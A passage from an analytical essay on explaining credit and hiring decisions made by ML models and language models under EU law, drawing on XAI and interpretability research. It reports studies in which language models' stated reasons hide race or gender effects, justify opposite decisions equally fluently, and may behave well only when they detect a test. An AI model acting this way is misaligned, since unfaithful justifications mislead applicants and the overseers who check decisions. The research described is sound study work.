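State and colleagues showed explanations to GDPR experts. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine usable questionnaires and interviewed six people for around half an hour each. The experts took the role of a bank's internal legal adviser. They considered two customers whom a random forest trained on German credit data had rejected as high-risk, one correctly and one wrongly.

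Every expert saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual decision: a SHAP chart, a table of DiCE counterfactuals, and a pair of LORE rules, one for the actual result and one for the opposite result.

| Explanation | Gives the reasons for the decision? | Enough to contest it? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | No | No | No |
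| SHAP, this decision | No, by a small majority | Evenly split | Clearly not |
| DiCE | No agreement | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | No | Half said no, half were undecided | Opinions varied |

After seeing the chart of the whole model, one expert did not think anyone could "build up a coherent argument solely on this explanation." This matches the CJEU's later position that an explanation must cover the result as well as the mechanism. The experts generally preferred explanations of the individual decision, and several wanted the charts to come with plain text and a justification for the decision. Some praised the counterfactuals for letting a customer check that the bank had entered her data correctly, though one thought they would mainly make her happy and do little to reveal discrimination.

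Only four to nine experts judged each explanation, so a "small majority" could be a margin of one person. The experts were lawyers and academics, and a customer who was refused might find the charts even harder to follow. Still, the results are a useful check on the scoring study, in which SHAP came first largely because it is faithful to the model. These experts were divided on whether a customer could use it to contest a decision. The CJEU's standard requires an explanation to be both faithful to the model and usable for contesting the decision, so a bank that sends an accurate SHAP chart with no further explanation would probably fall short.

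### Stating where an explanation holds

The *Explanation Cards* proposal addresses the related problem that people read more into an explanation than it supports. The borrower who planned to save for two years, for example, assumed the advice would still hold when she was older or if she saved more.

The researchers would require the provider to test these assumptions and print the results on a card. In their example, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, the card tells the applicant that she would get the loan with savings of 100 Deutschmarks, and that higher savings would also be fine as long as she does not open a checking account. It adds that her housing makes no difference but a new job might. The researchers proved that a counterfactual is uninformative about the model, in their technical sense, if it holds neither for small changes around the suggested data nor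 for similar applicants who make the same change.

A card for our applicant could show that without the missed payment she would have had 20 points more than she needed. She would then still have got the loan if she had been in her job for only ten months or had earned 400 euros a month less.

The card for SHAP is more technical. It plots the SHAP values for a heart patient and 50 similar patients, and shows how much the prediction changes when one feature changes. In one example, the SHAP values rise with age while the patient's predicted risk falls, because age also affects the values of other features. The card includes a warning to the doctor that the chart is unreliable in such a case, but doesn't correct the chart.

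The cards would help most with the EU's requirement that people can understand an explanation and act on it. The researchers suggest that providers could supply the cards to deployers under Article 13 of the AI Act. A provider can check a decision tree's boundaries exactly, but doing the same for a large network with hundreds of inputs would be much harder. The researchers have also left user testing for later work, so it is unclear whether applicants would read the warnings.

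### Whether explanations help people win

Researchers have little evidence about what people can do with any of these explanations. State and colleagues cite surveys from 2021 and 2023 that found researchers had tested only about a fifth of explanation methods on people. Most of these tests measure whether people understand or trust an explanation. In 2024, for instance, VanNostrand and colleagues found that people found counterfactuals easier to understand when these gave a range of acceptable values instead of a single value.

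No published experiment seems to have tested whether refused applicants who receive an explanation are more likely to get the decision overturned, or to succeed when they reapply. Researchers could test this by planting errors in applicants' files, giving each applicant one type of explanation, and counting how many find the error and persuade a reviewer.

Huang and Grote argue that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, which is a reason to expect them to do badly in such a test. Suppose our applicant earns 2,000 euros a month but the lender recorded 1,200. "Without the missed payment, we would have approved you" is true, but it leads her to check her payment record instead of the income figure.

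One proposal is to let people run a limited number of their own queries on the model. If an applicant was refused because of an error in her file, she could enter her real details, see that the program would approve her, and know that something in the file was wrong. The limit matters because people could reconstruct a simple formula from a few scores, though answers of only "approved" or "refused" would reveal much less.

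*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) goes further by proposing to present explanations as arguments that people can challenge with counter-arguments or exceptions. This suits someone who accepts that she missed a payment but says that her employer paid her late. The paper also lists testing in real judicial settings among the open problems.

### Models that need no post hoc explanation

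Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Lundberg and Lee, who built the SHAP method for explaining complex models, accept that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". An additive model, in which each factor contributes separately to the score, is a good candidate for an interpretable model even if the factors have nonlinear effects. For such a model, SHAP values show exactly how each factor affects the score.

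A common objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee wrote in 2017 that complex models often achieved the highest accuracy on large datasets. Accuracy matters to applicants too. If a formula wrongly refuses 60 of every 1,000 people who would have repaid, and a neural network refuses 50, ten more people get loans with the network. An additive formula also cannot capture interactions, such as a missed payment mattering less after ten years in the same job, unless someone adds a term for them.

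How much accuracy a lender would lose by using a simple model depends on its data, and it can measure the loss by training both kinds of model. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) points out that a task often has many models that are about equally accurate, and that some can be simpler than others. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) notes that researchers can already list all the near-optimal models of some simple kinds, including small scoring systems like the lending formula. A lender that has never looked for a simple model has weak grounds for saying that it needs a complex one. If it has looked and the gap in accuracy is large, its argument for the complex model is good, although the 50 people whom the network wrongly refuses will find it harder to prove the mistake.

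A simple model would solve only some of these problems. The lender would no longer need a surrogate or an approximation, and an authority could easily recalculate a score to catch a false explanation. But our applicant would still have several counterfactuals, the order of her reasons would still depend on the comparison group, and the lender could still change the weights before she applied again. The lender would also have to explain the formula in plain language. And a scoring formula needs facts already arranged in columns, so it cannot replace a language model that reads a whole CV or a claimant's letter.

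## Language model decisions and the priorities of interpretability research

A language model that rejects a job application can write its reasons in plain language, which a credit scoring network cannot do. This seems like an easy way to meet a duty to explain, if the reasons are true.

Suppose an employer in the EU uses a language model to screen applications for an IT job. The model receives the job description, information about the company and a CV. It writes a few sentences of reasoning and then answers "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get an interview. It rejects a man with eight years' experience because he has done too little work with cloud systems, and nobody at the company reads his application. Under the CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the employer must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to his data. The table shows three ways the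 employer could try to do this.

| Explanation | What the applicant might receive | What would make it untrue |
|---|---|---|
| The reason the model stated | "You have too little experience with cloud systems" | The decision depended on something else as well, or instead |
| Reruns with altered applications | "With a cloud certificate on your CV, the model would have said yes in 8 runs out of 10" | The employer reran a different version of the model, or the edit changed more than one thing |
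| A trace of internal features | "Features for cloud skills and seniority made a yes less likely" | The features do not mean what their labels suggest, or the trace misses part of the computation |

### The reason the model states

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested hiring decisions by language models on 111 real CVs from IT workers. The names were changed to signal a Black or white, male or female candidate, and every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With a short, simple prompt, the models invited each group at almost the same rate. Karvonen and Marks then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, location and culture from its careers page, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favouring Black over white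 candidates and women over men.

The models' reasoning did not reveal this. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the reasons given by three commercial models. Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a scenario where it invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For the 63 CVs on which its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, its reasoning never mentioned either.

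Our applicant could be in the same position. He may well lack cloud experience, and the model may count that against him. But if it would have invited a woman with the same CV, his sex made the difference, and the stated reason leaves that out.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test for seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. Their program uses a language model to read a few applications and propose factors that might affect the decision. For each factor, the program writes two versions of many applications, one with the factor and one without, and compares the tested model's decisions. It reports a factor if significantly more decisions change in one direction than in the other, and if the tested model cites the factor in no more than 30 percent of the cases where its decision changed.

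In hiring, the program found effects of about 3 to 5 points, including a preference for women in five of the seven models. One model, QwQ-32B, also preferred Spanish speakers, although the job description did not mention languages. On loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but it rarely cited religion when the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version and acceptable in the other.

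Other evidence supports models' stated reasons. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to judge short profiles, for example whether an employee was likely to leave, and to explain each answer. Other models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar profile, once with the explanation and once without it. The gain from an explanation is the share of prediction errors it removes. For example, raising accuracy from 70 to 79 percent removes 9 of every 30 errors, a gain of 30 percent. Gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent across the 18 models. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. But roughly 5 to 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the model's answer for the similar profile wrong.

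These findings are compatible with the hiring studies. A factor that changes 4 decisions in 100 hardly affects how predictable a model is, so an explanation could leave it out and still score well on this test. Stated reasons may therefore describe the main factors fairly well but still be a poor guide to discrimination. Mayne and colleagues also found that when the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more often misleading about education and occupation than about sex or race, so the misleading explanations do not mainly conceal sensitive characteristics.

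Asking for reasons can also change the decision. Karvonen and Marks found that with one company's description in the prompt, three commercial models showed a racial gap of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap when they reasoned first. The gap returned when the prompt also restricted selection to the top 10 percent. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of anonymised CVs, tests whether a request for reasons affects bias by running its hiring prompts with and without one. An employer that asks the model for reasons only after an applicant complains may therefore get an explanation of a different decision from the one the model originally made.

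An employer could also make the reasons more convincing without making them more accurate. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which edits to a text would change their own answers. Larger models more often named edits that worked. One style of prompt produced smaller edits that looked more like human reasons but were less likely to change the answer. Visible reasoning is also becoming less informative, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

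The stated reason alone is therefore weak evidence of what the employer actually applied, but it is worth keeping because the employer can check it.

### Rerunning the application

The simplest check is to change one thing in the CV and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Would this change your answer?* to investigate thousands of odd responses by language models. In 26 of 30 runs, for example, Gemma 3 misstated what a short piece of code did. When an AI agent renamed two of the code's parameters without changing what the code did, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs, so the original names had caused the error. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost one or two dollars.

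The same method could test our applicant's stated reason. Suppose the model outputs yes in 12 of 30 runs on his unchanged CV, and in 24 of 30 runs on a version with a cloud certificate. This would support the reason. It would also show that his unchanged CV leads to an invitation only 40 percent of the time, so the employer's procedure included a large element of chance. A truthful explanation should probably include this.

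Testing for discrimination takes more runs. If a woman's name raised the rate from 40 to 45 percent, 30 runs of each version would produce about 12 yeses for one and 13 or 14 for the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The employer would need around 1,500 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. *Thought Branches* (2025), which studied how one model screens CVs, generated 500 responses for every combination of CV and name, and even that many would often miss a gap of this size. The employer could set the model to always give the same answer to the same input, but then a trivial change of wording might flip the result. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that this sensitivity complicates tests that compare a model's answers to similar inputs.

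A small gap is easier to detect across many applicants than for one. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version only once but used 1,336 hiring applications. Their result can show that a model favours women in general, but not that our applicant would have got an interview with a woman's name.

An edit can also change more than intended. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a university's alumni network to anonymised CVs, and the models favoured candidates from two historically Black institutions. The university's name might have signalled prestige or location as well as race. Arcuschin and colleagues had another model check their edits for such problems, and it removed 42 percent of the proposed factors.

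The choice of which output to test also matters, because an employer that tested only who gets an interview would miss a difference in pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 CVs. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by about 1 to 3 percent, although studies of interview decisions mostly find a preference for women. Some of the gap came from wording, because the men's CVs used words like "decisive" and the women's used words like "empathetic".

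Despite these limits, reruns fit the legal duty better than the stated reason does, because they test the system that made the decision. They can do this only if the employer has recorded the exact prompt, the CV as the model received it, and the model's version, settings and output. Similarly, the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that compliance for multi-step AI agents will depend more on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting a model's reasoning.

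### Tracing internal features

A trace would be based on what happens inside the network rather than on its answers. As a language model processes a CV, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in these activations, such as one that corresponds to "cloud computing" or "female".

The most detailed method is circuit tracing, which *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes. Researchers replace parts of the network with a substitute whose features are easier to label. They then draw a graph from the words of the prompt, through the active features, to the possible next words, and weight each connection by its contribution. The graph describes the substitute, which only approximates the model, so it has the same weakness as the surrogate models that lenders might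 use to explain credit decisions.

Researchers mostly apply circuit tracing to short tasks. *ADAG* (2026), a system that labels these graphs automatically, traces tasks such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, mostly in a model with 8 billion parameters. A single CV in *Thought Branches* took up about 1,150 tokens (words or parts of words). Our applicant's model also wrote several sentences before its answer, with a separate computation for each word. No published study appears to have traced a whole hiring decision.

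It is easier to study one concept at a time. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for male and female names, and for Black and white ones, to find a direction for gender and another for race. At every layer, they then moved each activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction for gender, v·u is the activation's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint. Suppose male names average 6 and female names 2, so the midpoint is 4. If our applicant's activation is at 7, the edit subtracts 3 and moves it to 4, where a woman's would also end up. In the four open models edited this way, the gaps in interview rates fell to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

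Karvonen and Marks proposed this edit to reduce bias, but it could also help explain a single decision. If the employer applied only the gender edit and the model's rate of yeses on our applicant's CV clearly rose, gender had probably counted against him. This is another kind of rerun, but it makes the change inside the network instead of in the CV, so nobody has to find every clue to his gender first. Karvonen and Marks derived the race edit from names, yet it also reduced the bias that came from universities. However, an edit may also disturb something else that the model uses.

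Labels can also mislead. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) describes a direction for expertise built from statements by self-described experts and novices. Pushing Gemma-2-2B's activations along it raised the model's hiring rate from 49.6 to 74.6 percent, and pushing the other way lowered it to 24.8 percent, which is good evidence that the direction affects hiring. But in Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often scored higher on expertise than accepted ones, so a letter telling one of those rejected candidates "the model rated your expertise too low" would have been false.

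Tools that only read activations do worse. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a model's response and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations gave the agent no advantage over reading the text alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never mentioned that the first had caused the second. One tool's outputs explicitly included this causal link for only 0.6 percent of the changes that did alter the behaviour.

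Current methods can show that a network represents gender and that changing this representation changes the network's decisions, but they can't yet list everything that led to a particular rejection. An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet normally can't see the model's activations.

### Research on what individuals are owed

The laws compared earlier mostly entitle people to know which facts counted against them and roughly how much, and none gives them a general right to a trace. This is a strong reason to work first on faithful counterfactuals, better ways to select reasons, and decision records. An employer could use all three now, even if it cannot see the model's internals.

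Choosing which reasons to give is a harder research problem for a CV than for a credit application with three factors. An employer could delete, add or reword any sentence in the CV, so it may have hundreds of true counterfactuals to choose from, compared with the lender's handful.

Critics can object that reruns reveal only the effects of factors someone thought to test. An employer might test cloud experience, years of work and gender, and never discover that the model also favors Spanish speakers. Automated searches reduce this problem, and one of them found this preference, but they test only the factors a language model proposes. A person who gets an accurate letter about three factors therefore cannot know whether other factors also affected the decision.

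Researchers could measure progress by the accuracy and completeness of explanations. Suppose the employer's letter gives three reasons, and reruns confirm that two of them affected the decision. The letter's accuracy is then two thirds. If a wider search finds four factors that affected the decision, including those two, the letter's completeness is one half. Studies should report both rates, since an employer could reach perfect accuracy by giving just one reason it knows is correct. To check decision records, an outside tester could sample old decisions and count how many she can reproduce from what the employer kept.

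### Mechanistic evidence for authorities and courts

An authority or court can often see more than an applicant can, including trade secrets, so it could use mechanistic evidence that would be useless in a letter to the applicant. The best argument for using such evidence is that a model can pass a test of its decisions and still carry information that might affect them in other circumstances.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. The model approved 27.27 percent of the applications with white names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names, and decided differently in only 22 pairs. Inside the network, however, the average difference between the two groups grew from layer to layer until just before the end. When Tripathy and Buckmann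 multiplied this difference by 40 and added it to the middle layers for 32 approved applicants with white names, the model rejected almost all of them. The opposite change had much less effect on applicants with Black names. In another model, Qwen2.5, applicants with Black names were more affected.

A lender could answer that none of this harmed anybody, because the model approved both groups at the same rate. Discrimination law is generally concerned with how people are treated, and a human loan officer may also have associations that she never acts on. The experiment also used a much stronger signal than any name produces, because it multiplied the average difference by 40, from about 1 percent of the size of the activations to roughly 40 percent. It therefore shows that the information could change a decision, but not that it did.

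That answer is convincing for decisions already tested, but less so for new ones. The models in the hiring study looked fair until the prompt described a real company. An authority can't test every prompt that employers will write. Evidence from inside a model might help it choose which ones to test, but nobody has yet shown this. In the hiring study, more realistic tests of the models' decisions exposed the problem.

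A second possible use of internal edits in court is to help people who claim discrimination. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains that they may have to produce a less discriminatory model that works equally well, although they lack the data and resources to build one. In the hiring study, an internal edit nearly removed the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B and lowered its score on the knowledge test by only 0.1 points. A court-appointed expert with access to an employer's model could try the same edit and check whether the model still picked suitable candidates.

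An expert who found nothing would prove much less. Tripathy and Buckmann also used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can label. They found no feature for race, even though they could reverse the model's decisions with a racial signal. An auditor who relied on that tool alone might have cleared the model. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), showing credibly that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is a largely unsolved problem, even when the model's weights are public.

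Before courts rely on mechanistic evidence, they need to know how often it is wrong. Researchers could hide biases in some models and leave others alone, then give one team access to the models' internals and another team, with the same budget, only the inputs and outputs. They would then count how many of the hidden biases each team finds and how many it wrongly reports in the unaltered models. The team without the internals would be hard to beat, since when Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to secretly favour or reject certain applicants, their program found 34 of the 40 biases without looking inside the model.

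*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives some idea of what a model's internal states can add. It predicts when a language model that grades answers will mark one unfairly. On unfamiliar kinds of data, one detector based on internal states scored 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a language model given only the text scored 0.63. The same detector scored 0.93 on familiar data, so a method that works for one employer's model and prompts could be much less reliable for another's.

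### Justification instead of explanation

Górski objects to giving people technical explanations at all. The objection rests on a distinction between discovery, how someone arrives at a conclusion, and justification, the reasons that support it. A judge has to give the facts, the legal rules and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects her to describe which neurons fired or how her mind wandered while she was deciding the case. Górski compares a credit score with expert evidence in court. Under Polish law an expert's opinion does not bind the judge, and she can't justify a judgment just by saying that the expert decided the matter.

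On this view, our applicant needs to know what the job requires, why the employer considers cloud experience necessary, and where his CV falls short. He could then argue that the requirement is unreasonable or that his work on remote servers meets it. Prajescu and Confalonieri, who also favour arguments, think people cannot challenge some other forms of explanation at all. A SHAP chart might show him that the word "helpdesk" counted against him, but not whether this was a good reason to reject him.

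Language models are already troublingly good at justifying decisions. When Claude Sonnet 4 approved one version of a loan application and rejected the other, it gave a sensible financial argument each time, and either argument might have satisfied a reader who saw only that one. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. Such rules would catch a false statement about our applicant's CV, but not a true statement about something that did not affect the decision.

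Górski could fairly answer that human judges also have hidden motives, and that courts control them by testing whether the written reasons support the result. An unjustified rejection is also a problem, even when the employer explains it perfectly, and interpretability research would not fix that. But the law requires an explanation of what the employer "actually applied". A justification can meet that duty only if it describes the decision truthfully, so it seems better to require both a justification and a truthful explanation. Górski would use the output of explanation tools in the justification, so the two approaches are less opposed than they first appear.

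One good test is whether the employer follows its own justification. Suppose the employer tells our applicant that the job requires three years of cloud experience. An auditor could look at 200 other applicants with less than three years of it. If the model invited 60 of them, the employer was not applying that rule. Researchers could also ask independent lawyers whether a justification supports the decision, and count how many applicants find a relevant argument in it. The auditor's test is the most important, because a fluent but false justification could do well on the other two.

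### Whether safety research should follow these laws

Much interpretability research instead aims to find out whether an AI system might behave dangerously. Laws on automated decisions may be a poor guide for that work, because they concern one decision about one person, which anyone with the record and the model can usually rerun. Safety researchers worry more about rare behaviour, and about models that behave well only because something in the prompt suggests a test. They also do not have to explain a decision to an applicant in a short, simple letter. A research team that optimised its methods for such letters might get better at writing plausible accounts without improving at finding hidden goals.

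Karvonen and colleagues give some support to this view, arguing that interpretability tools matter most where no other method can check the answer. For example, a model may have recognised that it was being tested without saying so, and there may be no clean edit to the prompt that would show whether it did. For our applicant's rejection, by contrast, rerunning the model with an edited prompt is easy and more reliable than any current tool for reading activations. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes a full mechanistic account of long tasks by AI agents as far out of reach. It finds more promise in studying particular mechanisms, such as those that make a model follow harmful instructions or suppress oversight.

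The best reply is that hiring and credit decisions are useful practice because researchers can check the answers. If an interpretability tool cannot detect that a name changed a hiring decision, there is little reason to trust its results about a motive that nobody can verify. Karvonen and colleagues defend their own tests similarly. Such tools looked better in earlier studies, but those studies mostly used models trained to behave strangely or hide information, which stood out in the activations. The cause of an ordinary decision is usually something in the prompt, and it is harder to distinguish from the rest of the prompt.

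This reply justifies using legal cases as tests, but it does not show that the law should determine every research priority. A safety team would have good reason to test a tool on hiring decisions, but much less reason to spend years making the tool's output readable for applicants.

A suitable measure of progress is how much a tool improves predictions of a model's behaviour compared with reading the text alone, first for ordinary decisions and then for models trained to behave differently under test. Researchers could also count how often a tool suggests a cause that experiments later confirm and that nobody could have guessed from the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a model's behaviour. None met this second standard, because in all four a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour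 alone.
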